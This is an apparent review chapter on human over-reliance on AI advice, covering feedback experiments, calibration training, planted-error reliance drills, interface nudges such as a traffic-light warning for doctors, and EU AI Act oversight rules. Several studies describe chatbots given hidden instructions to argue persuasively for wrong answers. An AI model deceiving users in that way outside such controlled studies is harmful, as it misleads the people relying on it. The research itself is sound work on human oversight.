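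Some facts about AI are useful without any practice. Someone who knows that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data, as Chiang and Yin's participants did, has a reason to check some answers and not others. The consultants' overview apparently lacked anything this specific to the case they were about to solve. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word doesn't help a pupil decide whether its answer to a puzzle is right, because the chatbot produces right and wrong answers in the same way.

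Practising an action isn't enough either if it doesn't help pupils catch the error. A pupil who has learned to ask ChatGPT for its reasoning may get a fluent defence of a wrong answer. She still has to read it closely enough to notice an impossible result, such as an object that weighs minus 200 grams.

A fair comparison would randomly assign pupils to one of two lessons of equal length, one on how chatbots work and one spent checking chatbot answers. Both groups would then judge a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers, with enough time and information to check them. Until someone runs that experiment, a teacher with an hour should probably explain briefly where chatbots tend to go wrong and have pupils spend the rest of the time checking answers, including plenty that are right.

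## Does practice with AI errors and feedback work?

Practice with feedback teaches people fairly well how far to trust a particular AI system, but less reliably which of its answers to reject. Exercises designed to show people their own mistakes have had mostly disappointing results, and one may have made people worse at using good advice.

### The learning loop

Suppose a man practises with a chatbot on quiz questions. He is asked whether Rome or New York is further north, and he answers New York. He then sees that the chatbot answered Rome, but keeps his own answer. When he learns that Rome is correct, he decides to give the chatbot more weight on the next geography question.

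If he hadn't answered first, he might have read "Rome", felt that he had known it all along, and missed the evidence that the chatbot could answer a question he couldn't. If he had only seen the chatbot's answers marked right or wrong, he would have learned how often it was right but wouldn't have practised choosing between its answer and his own. If nobody had told him the correct answer, he would have known only that he and the chatbot disagreed. And if he had stopped after one question, he would have had no chance to use what he had learned.

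Ordinary chatbot use lacks much of this, because people often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's and may never learn whether the chatbot was right.

### What people learn from an adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people never learn the correct answers. In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

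Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the last question, it always argued against the student's own answer. The last question was one the student had been unsure about in Experiments 1 and 2 (251 students in total), and the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence in Experiment 3 (420 students). The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

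| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure students, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident students, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident students, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students followed a reliable adviser much more often than an unreliable one. Without feedback, the two rates were 38% and 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All the students had read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but without feedback, that warning followed by four wrong answers in a row did not make them more careful.

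In Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the last question. Students who had learned from feedback that it was right four times out of four were easier to mislead than students who had the same adviser without feedback. The adviser talked 67% of the feedback group out of a right answer, compared with 38% of the other group. With about 50 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 percentage points.

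Following the adviser may still have been sensible. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so an adviser with a perfect record was probably more reliable than their own certainty. This is the kind of case Fok and Weld have in mind when they object to judging reliance by its outcome.

Students in these experiments learned from feedback how much to trust the adviser overall, but not which of its answers to trust. In Experiment 1, the adviser was right about the last question for half of the students. Students followed it 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, and their accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, however, people who received pay and feedback got better at rejecting wrong answers, probably because they could solve the puzzles themselves.

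Students without feedback did resist some false answers. In Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they didn't become warier of an adviser whose false answers they had already rejected. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

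Even students who recognised a bad adviser sometimes followed it. After Experiment 1, those who had received feedback on an adviser that was always wrong rated their likelihood of following it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet they had adopted its last answer 61% of the time. This is partly understandable, because they had been close to guessing on that question, and people that unsure would often switch anyway.

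In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone got feedback. People followed GPT-5 on the last question 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This may be because the human advisers often explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

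The sessions were short, and nobody earned money for correct answers. People with more at stake might look harder for signs that an adviser is unreliable.

### Learning to read misleading confidence scores

Feedback can also help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones if something visible distinguishes them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. They decided whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct decision.

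Over 50 rounds, the AI was right half the time. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by working out what the confidence scores meant. Li and Steyvers gave different groups different kinds of scores:

| When the AI was usually right | Correct decisions, first 10 rounds | Correct decisions, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
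| Overconfident: score above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: score above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have got 97% right. In the standard group, acceptance of the AI's right answers rose from 72% to 90%, and acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. By the formulas in the worked example, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2 while the criterion barely changed, so participants, unlike the woman in that example, became better judges without becoming more suspicious.

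Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 50% becomes 0 and higher probabilities become positive numbers. In the model,

log-odds that the person gives the AI = b + w × log-odds of the AI's confidence score

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is the weight he gives to its score. After each round, both change in proportion to his surprise. If he thought the AI had a 70% chance of being right and it was wrong, the surprise is −0.7. For errors by the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for b was 0.46, so b would fall by 0.46 × 0.7, or about 0.32.

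In the overconfident group, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and the average w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. With those averages, a participant who saw a score of 60% would have given the AI about a 70% chance of being right at first and about 32% by the end. The AI was hardly ever right at that score, so the later estimate would have been closer but still too high.

The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the group that saw them, 44% of participants got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants gave the score almost no weight on average. They had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned to treat it as a bad one.

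Learning to interpret a chatbot's confident tone would probably be harder, because the tone isn't a number with a fixed meaning and users rarely get 50 immediate corrections in ten minutes. Li and Steyvers didn't test whether participants retained what they learned or could apply it to another AI. Participants also couldn't judge the dots themselves, so they had nothing to notice about their own thinking.

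### Showing people how they misjudge themselves

Feedback on people's own performance might do more to help them notice when they rely too much on AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had 249 people answer six multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of the six. Participants estimated how many they had got right. About half then did a tutorial of four more questions that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six new questions and estimated their score again.

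Of the people who had the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their first score. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, and He and colleagues call the tutorial highly effective at improving self-assessment. But that analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. People selected for a bad first guess will usually guess better next time, even without a tutorial. A fair test would compare these 87 with people who guessed equally badly and had no tutorial.

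The same problem affects the most alarming result, that people who had underestimated themselves got 73% of the questions right before the tutorial and only 55% after it. People who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators think they were better than the AI. That is possible, but some of them had probably been lucky on the first six questions, and both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

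People who overestimated themselves relied on the AI less than others. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. Showing people that they overrate themselves could therefore lead them to follow AI more. Following it more would have been reasonable here, because the AI alone scored higher than the average participant did with its help.

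Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in individual answers instead of their estimates of a total score. They reasoned that overconfident people reject good advice and underconfident people accept bad advice. They tested three remedies: considering the opposite of one's answer, treating the answer as a bet, and getting feedback on how well confidence matched accuracy.

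When people worked without AI, thinking the opposite and getting feedback both improved their calibration, though they found thinking the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In a further experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's confidence improved their performance and reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance. This may be because knowing you are unsure gives you a reason to take advice, but doesn't help you see when advice is wrong.

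### Debugging an AI as training

Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju of Delft University of Technology, two of the researchers behind the logic tutorial, later had people look for an AI's faults directly. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI gave advice on each review and highlighted the words that most influenced its judgement. Its advice was correct for 80% of the reviews in the main task.

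Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews. They corrected the highlights where necessary, marked the AI's advice as right or wrong, and learned after each review what they had missed. He and colleagues hoped the exercise would help people judge the AI's accuracy and rely on it more appropriately, but the results showed neither improvement.

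| After the AI disagreed with them | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 36% | 39% |
| Accuracy over all reviews | 67% | 63% |

The changes in reliance were not statistically significant overall, but the drop in accuracy was. Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad before the exercise, and they were no better at it afterwards. Fatigue may explain some of the drop in accuracy, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

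He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off it. Its advice was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise, but on only a fifth of those in the main task. Including many errors in such an exercise gives people more practice but also makes the AI look worse than it is. However, participants already thought the AI was right only about 58% of the time, and that estimate hardly changed over the whole study.

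The Berlin students who met planted failures did become more careful, but they could check the aid against instrument readings. People can't tell by rereading a hotel review whether its writer stayed at the hotel, so in a task like this they can learn that the AI makes mistakes without learning how to find them.

### Asking students how much AI changed their minds

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that does ask people about their own reliance. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a patient's case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

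Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those who stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

However, the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped them. A student whose ranking got worse and who reported a strong influence was therefore describing her reasoning correctly. The students seem to have had some sense of when AI had changed their minds, which is mildly encouraging about self-detection. It probably helped that they had ranked the diagnoses beforehand and could see which ones had moved.

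An instructor could ask each student, before revealing the diagnosis, to predict whether her new ranking was more accurate than her old one. This would test whether students knew that they had changed their rankings for the worse. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such cases with a teacher-led discussion, which could supply the missing feedback. Their exercise had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture made students more perceptive.

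### Planting errors without notice

In ordinary use, people get no warning that some of an AI's answers are wrong, and an exercise can imitate this by planting errors without telling learners. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) did this in a classroom tool that 115 learners aged 8 to 18 used to build their own chatbots.

A separate AI model graded each pupil's instructions to the chatbot. If it rated them unclear, unspecific or incoherent, the tool rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it still read well but was substantially wrong. The pupils had no sign that this was happening and couldn't switch it off, but they could have another model check a reply or compare the replies of two models. The errors stopped once a pupil's instructions were good enough.

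In surveys before and after the course, the middle and high school pupils reported becoming more aware of hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. The planted errors may not have caused this change, because the course also included lessons on hallucinations and had no control group. The pupils were also rating their own awareness, and other courses have shown that such ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour.

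The tool may even have taught pupils, falsely, that clear instructions prevent errors, because it linked errors to unclear instructions. A chatbot can also answer a clear question wrongly. One pupil added a rule that the chatbot should always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". His evidence was that the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. Those words don't show that it checked anything, and if the replies did improve, that may be because the tool had stopped planting errors.

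### How a reliance drill works

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills that secretly put a mistake into the help an employee gets from AI, to see whether the employee catches it. One of their examples is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients.

The organisers first choose the mistake. It has to be important enough that a competent doctor should catch it, but not so obvious that anyone would. They can write it by hand or secretly instruct the model to mislead. In one demonstration, such an instruction led GPT-4o mini to link a heart sound to the wrong defect and give a short, plausible explanation. Without the instruction, the model usually answered correctly.

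They then assess the risks. For the emails, they could have the system block any message with a planted mistake from reaching a patient, and let doctors suspend the drills when something is urgent. Some work is too dangerous for live drills. For controlling nuclear weapons, for example, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

During the drill, the system might plant a mistake in one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that email unchanged, the organisers stop it and record that she may be relying on AI too much. Afterwards they check that the drill has done no harm and explain its purpose to her. If she missed the mistake, she first gets a simple warning. If she keeps missing mistakes, she may have to take a course. If many doctors keep missing them, the hospital may need to change how it uses AI.

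Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of drills but offer no experimental evidence that drills work. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. The researchers would compare total scores as well as over-reliance, to see whether the drills had made students reject too much of the AI's advice. Adding a group that got the planted mistakes without feedback would show whether the feedback mattered.

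The Berlin experiments are probably the closest existing evidence, since one unannounced failure made students check more carefully. But those students were doing a single task in a laboratory and knew how to check it. A doctor who answers all kinds of questions might learn to watch only for the sort of mistake she last missed.

Drills as rare as one in a thousand would also give little information about any one person. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails every working day would meet about five drills a year. If she catches only half of planted mistakes, she still has roughly a one-in-five chance of catching at least four of the five. To judge her fairly, the hospital would have to plant mistakes more often or combine several years of results.

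A more serious problem is that a person can pass every drill by distrusting everything. In the worked example, the woman would have done clearly better after her course on drills based on the harmful corrections, even though her total score fell. Organisers should therefore also record how often people reject or needlessly rewrite correct AI output.

Hunter and colleagues compare drills to simulated phishing, in which a company sends employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. The methods are similar, but an employee loses nothing by distrusting every scam, whereas AI output is usually useful, so a doctor who becomes suspicious of all of it loses its benefits. Even if simulated phishing makes employees better at avoiding scams, it doesn't follow that drills would make them better at using AI.

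### Deception and general distrust

Planting errors deceives people, and some may believe the errors. The Deusto participants kept repeating an AI's mistakes after the researchers had switched it off. Anyone who plants a false answer should therefore tell people afterwards exactly what was false. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception, and afterwards gave them a full list of the questions and correct answers.

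An employer could similarly announce drills without giving the dates. Employees would then know what they had agreed to, but the warning might make them more careful than usual for a while. Children are a harder case because they may not understand what they are agreeing to and may be less able to correct a false belief later.

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make employees anxious, because a trick could come at any time. Employees might also turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, which would defeat the purpose of the drills and could expose confidential information. Both problems seem more likely if managers use the results to punish people, so it may be better to show individual results only to the employee and give managers the totals.

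Drills could also make people distrust AI more than they should. If an AI is right 95% of the time, planting a mistake in one answer in a thousand would lower its accuracy to about 94.9%, too small a change to justify trusting it less. But a doctor who has been fooled once may remember that much better than the hundreds of good drafts she has used. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining after each drill that AI can also catch things a doctor would overlook. It would probably also help to tell her the AI's normal error rate and how many good drafts she has accepted since the last drill.

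A drill could also give people feedback on how well they notice their own over-reliance. Before revealing the planted mistake, the organisers could ask the doctor which of her last 20 emails she had sent without reading properly, then show her how long she had kept each one open. A few seconds on a long email would be good evidence that she hadn't read it, while several minutes would be weaker evidence that she had, since she might have been on the phone. She would learn something about her habits even if she had caught the mistake.

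## Should checking be taught to users or built into the tool?

Tools should probably prompt users to check an answer wherever the prompt can point to something worth checking, because people who know how to check often don't. But users also need to know a few checks themselves, since many chatbots don't interrupt them when they copy a wrong answer.

### Five checks a user can learn

The tenant whose landlord wants to charge her for repainting could check the chatbot's answer in five ways. The table shows what each check might reveal and how a tool could prompt or force it.

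| Check | What it can expose | How a tool could build it in |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before looking | That the AI changed her mind, or that she had no view of her own | Hide the AI's answer until she has typed hers |
| State a confidence | Certainty that comes from the AI's tone instead of from evidence | Ask for a rating before and after she reads the answer |
| Name what would show the AI wrong | That she has looked only for support | Ask her for it, or show the best argument against the answer |
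| Verify one claim at its source | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support it | Link each claim to the passage behind it |
| Explain the answer without the text | That she followed the wording but not the reasoning | Hide the answer and ask her to summarise it |

If the tenant writes down "I doubt he can charge me for a few marks" before she opens the chat, she can't later believe that she always expected to pay. The medical students who ranked their diagnoses before consulting a chatbot had the same advantage.

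The drawback of answering first is that people may cling to their answer, as they often did in the data Berger and colleagues pooled. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. Participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% right alone and only 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, their odds of switching to an answer that contradicted their own were 42% lower. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the AI better if they hadn't.

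The same experiment suggests why it may help users to rate their confidence more than once. The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but accuracy stayed about the same (49.8% before and 48.8% after). If the tenant rates her confidence before and after she reads the chatbot's reasons, she can see whether it has risen and, if it has, ask herself what she learned that justifies the rise.

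If she names what would show the AI wrong, she knows what to look for. In this case, that would be a rule that makes landlords pay for ordinary wear. Otherwise, she might search for "landlord can charge for repainting" and find pages that agree with the chatbot. Ma and colleagues tested a related exercise, thinking the opposite, but it improved people's calibration when they worked without AI, which is different from catching an AI's mistake.

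To verify a claim, a user has to leave the chat or open a link. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's trust in an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but clickable sources encouraged people to rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

If one of an answer's ten claims is false, checking one at random will find the false one only 10% of the time. She should instead check the claim her money depends on, which is that landlords may charge for any marks at all. She should also note what the source shows about it, because some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed and still didn't take in what the readings showed.

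Explaining an AI's answer without looking at it tests whether a user has understood the answer, but not whether it is true. The software builders who didn't know that an AI tool had added a feature might have found out this way.

Nobody could do all these checks for every question. The tenant might spend ten minutes checking a chatbot's answer before she pays her landlord several hundred dollars, but skip the checks for a soup recipe.

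### Interfaces that make people think first

Researchers call a design feature "cognitive forcing" if it makes people think before they can follow an AI's advice. For example, it might impose a delay or ask for the user's own answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues tested several such features in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary, the features reduced over-reliance but often made the tools less usable and less satisfying. They also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may be least effective for the users who need them most.

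The poor ratings are a practical problem because a company that drops the features its users complain about may well drop the ones that work.

Making a check easier may therefore be better than making the answer harder to get. Welzel and Vincent also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and rely on the AI less when checking its advice takes less effort than doing the task. A link that opens the relevant paragraph of a tenancy law reduces that effort. A ten-second delay may give the tenant time to wonder whether she should check, but it doesn't make checking easier.

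### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to an AI's advice. Each of 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the advice.

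A control group saw plain advice, and a second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had been least sure of, using red for words it had given less than about a 37% chance and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The last group saw the model's reasoning without its conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

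The table shows how often, on the logic questions, people switched to the advice when it contradicted their own answer. The discrimination and criterion figures are calculated from those rates using the formulas in the worked example.

| | Control | Reminder | Highlighting | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
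| Discrimination (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.07 |

All three groups followed wrong advice less often than the control group. But the highlighting group and the hidden-answer group also seem to have followed right advice less often. Neither reliably improved in appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measure by dividing the rate in the first row by the rate in the second. None of the changes made people's final answers reliably more accurate.

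The reminder was the only change that produced a statistically significant improvement in appropriate reliance (p = .04), and only on the logic questions. That was one success in 12 comparisons of this kind, so it could easily be luck. The improvement is also hard to explain, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources. People who read "remember to verify this information" could only think about the question again, which may have been enough for a logic puzzle but wouldn't be for a question about a visa.

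A forced step can put people off good and bad advice about equally, as it did in the jar task. With plain advice, people moved at least slightly towards it 91% of the time when it would have improved their estimate and 85% of the time when it wouldn't. When they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the rates fell to 67% and 57%. Their d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, hardly changed (0.30 and 0.26). Some people may have ignored the advice because they didn't think it was worth doing the calculation.

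Highlighting may have failed because a model's uncertainty about a word differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model might give "house" and "home" similar probabilities in a true sentence, yet give a false date a high probability. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, so the highlighting may have worked like a general warning.

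Bo and colleagues also compared people's confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one (p = .02). There was no such general pattern for the jars. Bo and colleagues take their results as a sign that users aren't aware of their own reliance, but they only asked people how sure they were of their answers, not how people had reached them.

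These results don't show whether answering first helps, because all four groups answered first. Bo and colleagues point out that this step may count as cognitive forcing. The three changes might have more effect on people who open a chatbot without an answer of their own.

### A traffic light for doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a clearer benefit in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six fictitious cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the doctors could consult if they wished. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Every doctor had already completed at least ten hours of training in using language models.

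One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

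This is good evidence that a tool can help people who are still vulnerable after training, as trained doctors were in the earlier trial with planted errors. But it doesn't show that the doctors became better at judging advice themselves. The rating for each case was an average from three other language models, so doctors could do better just by relying on those models as well as on ChatGPT.

A warning light may still be worthwhile even if it leads users to check only the cases it flags. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A doctor who has no light and checks 50 cases at random will review about five of the errors. Now suppose a light turns red for eight of the errors and for 12 correct recommendations. If she checks only the red cases, she will review eight errors in 20 checks, but she will accept the other two without looking. If the light turned red for only three of the errors,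 she would review fewer than she did without it, and she would probably feel safer.

The light may also work less well in a hospital than in the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar texts may agree with it, and the light will then stay green.

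The 7.6 points also combine the effects of both pieces of information, and cover both sound and flawed recommendations. A doctor could use ChatGPT's general accuracy to decide how much to trust it overall, but she would need the light to know which case to look at again. Anyone building this into a hospital's software would need to know which of the two had helped. They would also want to know whether doctors who used the light for a month and then lost it checked more or less than they had before.

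### Different tasks need different help

A feature that helps with one task may not help with another. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people difficult visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing picture in a pattern, and gave 80 other people logic questions from the law school admission test. Twenty of the people doing visual puzzles worked without AI. Everyone else saw an AI's answer to each of their ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Some also saw a written explanation or the probability the AI assigned to each option.

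| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation by AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
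| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, people given the AI's own explanations did much better than people given any other kind of help. They agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which got 60% right. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

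On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected the fewest errors, though the differences between kinds of help could be due to chance. People got only 24.6% right without the AI's answer, and seeing it helped a lot. Adding an explanation or probabilities didn't reliably help further.

This may be because readers can compare an argument about a short passage with the passage itself and see where it goes wrong. Checking a written account of how shapes change across a grid may be harder than looking at the puzzle itself. That would fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding about the effort of checking. But the AI also differed between tasks, which makes them harder to compare. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the AI help on the logic questions. On the visual puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised system called DCNet supplied the probabilities. Also, only 20 people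 used each kind of help.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule for when to rely on the AI would have done on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this from answers they already had, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that some tools could decide when to rely on the AI better than their users can. People would then need to think hard only about the cases where the AI was unsure.

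### Who should carry the burden?

People who want to change the tools argue that awareness isn't enough. Mosier and Skitka said roughly in 1999 that design isn't human-centred if it ignores the shortcuts people take. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them and argues that European law relies on human oversight without any evidence that it works. That overstates the problem, because people in many experiments caught some of an AI's errors, though they also missed many.

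A better argument for changing the tool is that the users who most need to check are often those who feel sure, so they see no reason to start. A tool can prompt them anyway, and it can reach millions of people who will never take a course. Some causes of over-reliance also have little to do with what users know. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists tiredness, workload and screen design among them. An employer who gives staff fewer cases to review may reduce over-reliance without making anyone more aware of it.

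The case for teaching users is that tools vary. A nurse may use software with a traffic light at work and a chatbot without one at home. Companies can also remove a safeguard in the next update, and they have some reason to, because people prefer tools that don't interrupt them. Only the user knows what is at stake. The same question about a visa might come from someone who flies tomorrow or from someone writing a short story. A habit of checking the claim that matters most would work with both of the nurse's programs, and with advice from other people.

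The evidence suggests a weakness in each approach. Users can stop noticing prompts built into the tool, as may have happened with the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment. Skills taught to users may not transfer to new situations as well as supporters hope. Even within the same system, the Berlin students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had already encountered.

It seems sensible to divide checking between the tool and its users according to who has the relevant information. For example, a chatbot's maker can show whether the chatbot looked up the current visa rules, and a traveller can decide whether her trip matters enough to check the consulate's website.

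A tool can also keep a record that people could use to judge their own behavior. Welzel and Vincent built a writing program that shows writers, as they work, how closely their text resembles an AI's suggestions. In a small trial, four students used it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of how much they were reusing. This is closer to self-detection than a traffic light is, because it tells people about their own actions. But reuse isn't the same as over-reliance. A student who copies a good sentence after thinking about it may have done nothing wrong. The program might also give a reassuring score to a student who has put an AI's bad argument into her own words.

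An experiment could test both positions. Researchers would randomly assign people to learn a few checks, use a chatbot that prompts them to check, do both, or do neither. After a few weeks, everyone would switch to an ordinary chatbot and answer questions that it sometimes got wrong. If people who had learned the checks still used them, while those who had only seen prompts stopped checking, that would support teaching. If both groups stopped, that would be a good reason to keep the prompts in the tool.

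### What the EU AI Act requires

European law puts some of the burden on the companies that supply AI systems and some on the people who oversee them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in areas such as education and credit scoring. Paragraph 4(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias.

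As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Companies that make AI systems, and organisations that use them, previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission had first proposed weakening it further by making itself and the member states responsible for promoting AI literacy instead. In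 *EU AI Act* (2026), the AI education platform AI Campus welcomed the decision to keep a duty for companies.

The legislators made the change because they thought a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. A less strict duty also makes some sense because nobody knows much about which lessons work. But an employer could perhaps meet it by handing out a text about how chatbots predict words, and a similar text made Estonian pupils reject more of ChatGPT's right answers.

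Article 14 has a similar weakness. Someone can know that people tend to over-rely on AI without noticing that she is doing it herself. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will try to comply just by telling overseers that the bias exists, although warning labels alone have had mixed results. They argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, companies should have to take measures that make over-reliance less likely.

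Laux and Ruschemeier also find the duty lopsided because it falls on the company that makes the system, while over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses it, which controls the overseer's training and workload. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts could plausibly read the two articles together, so that both organisations would have to act.

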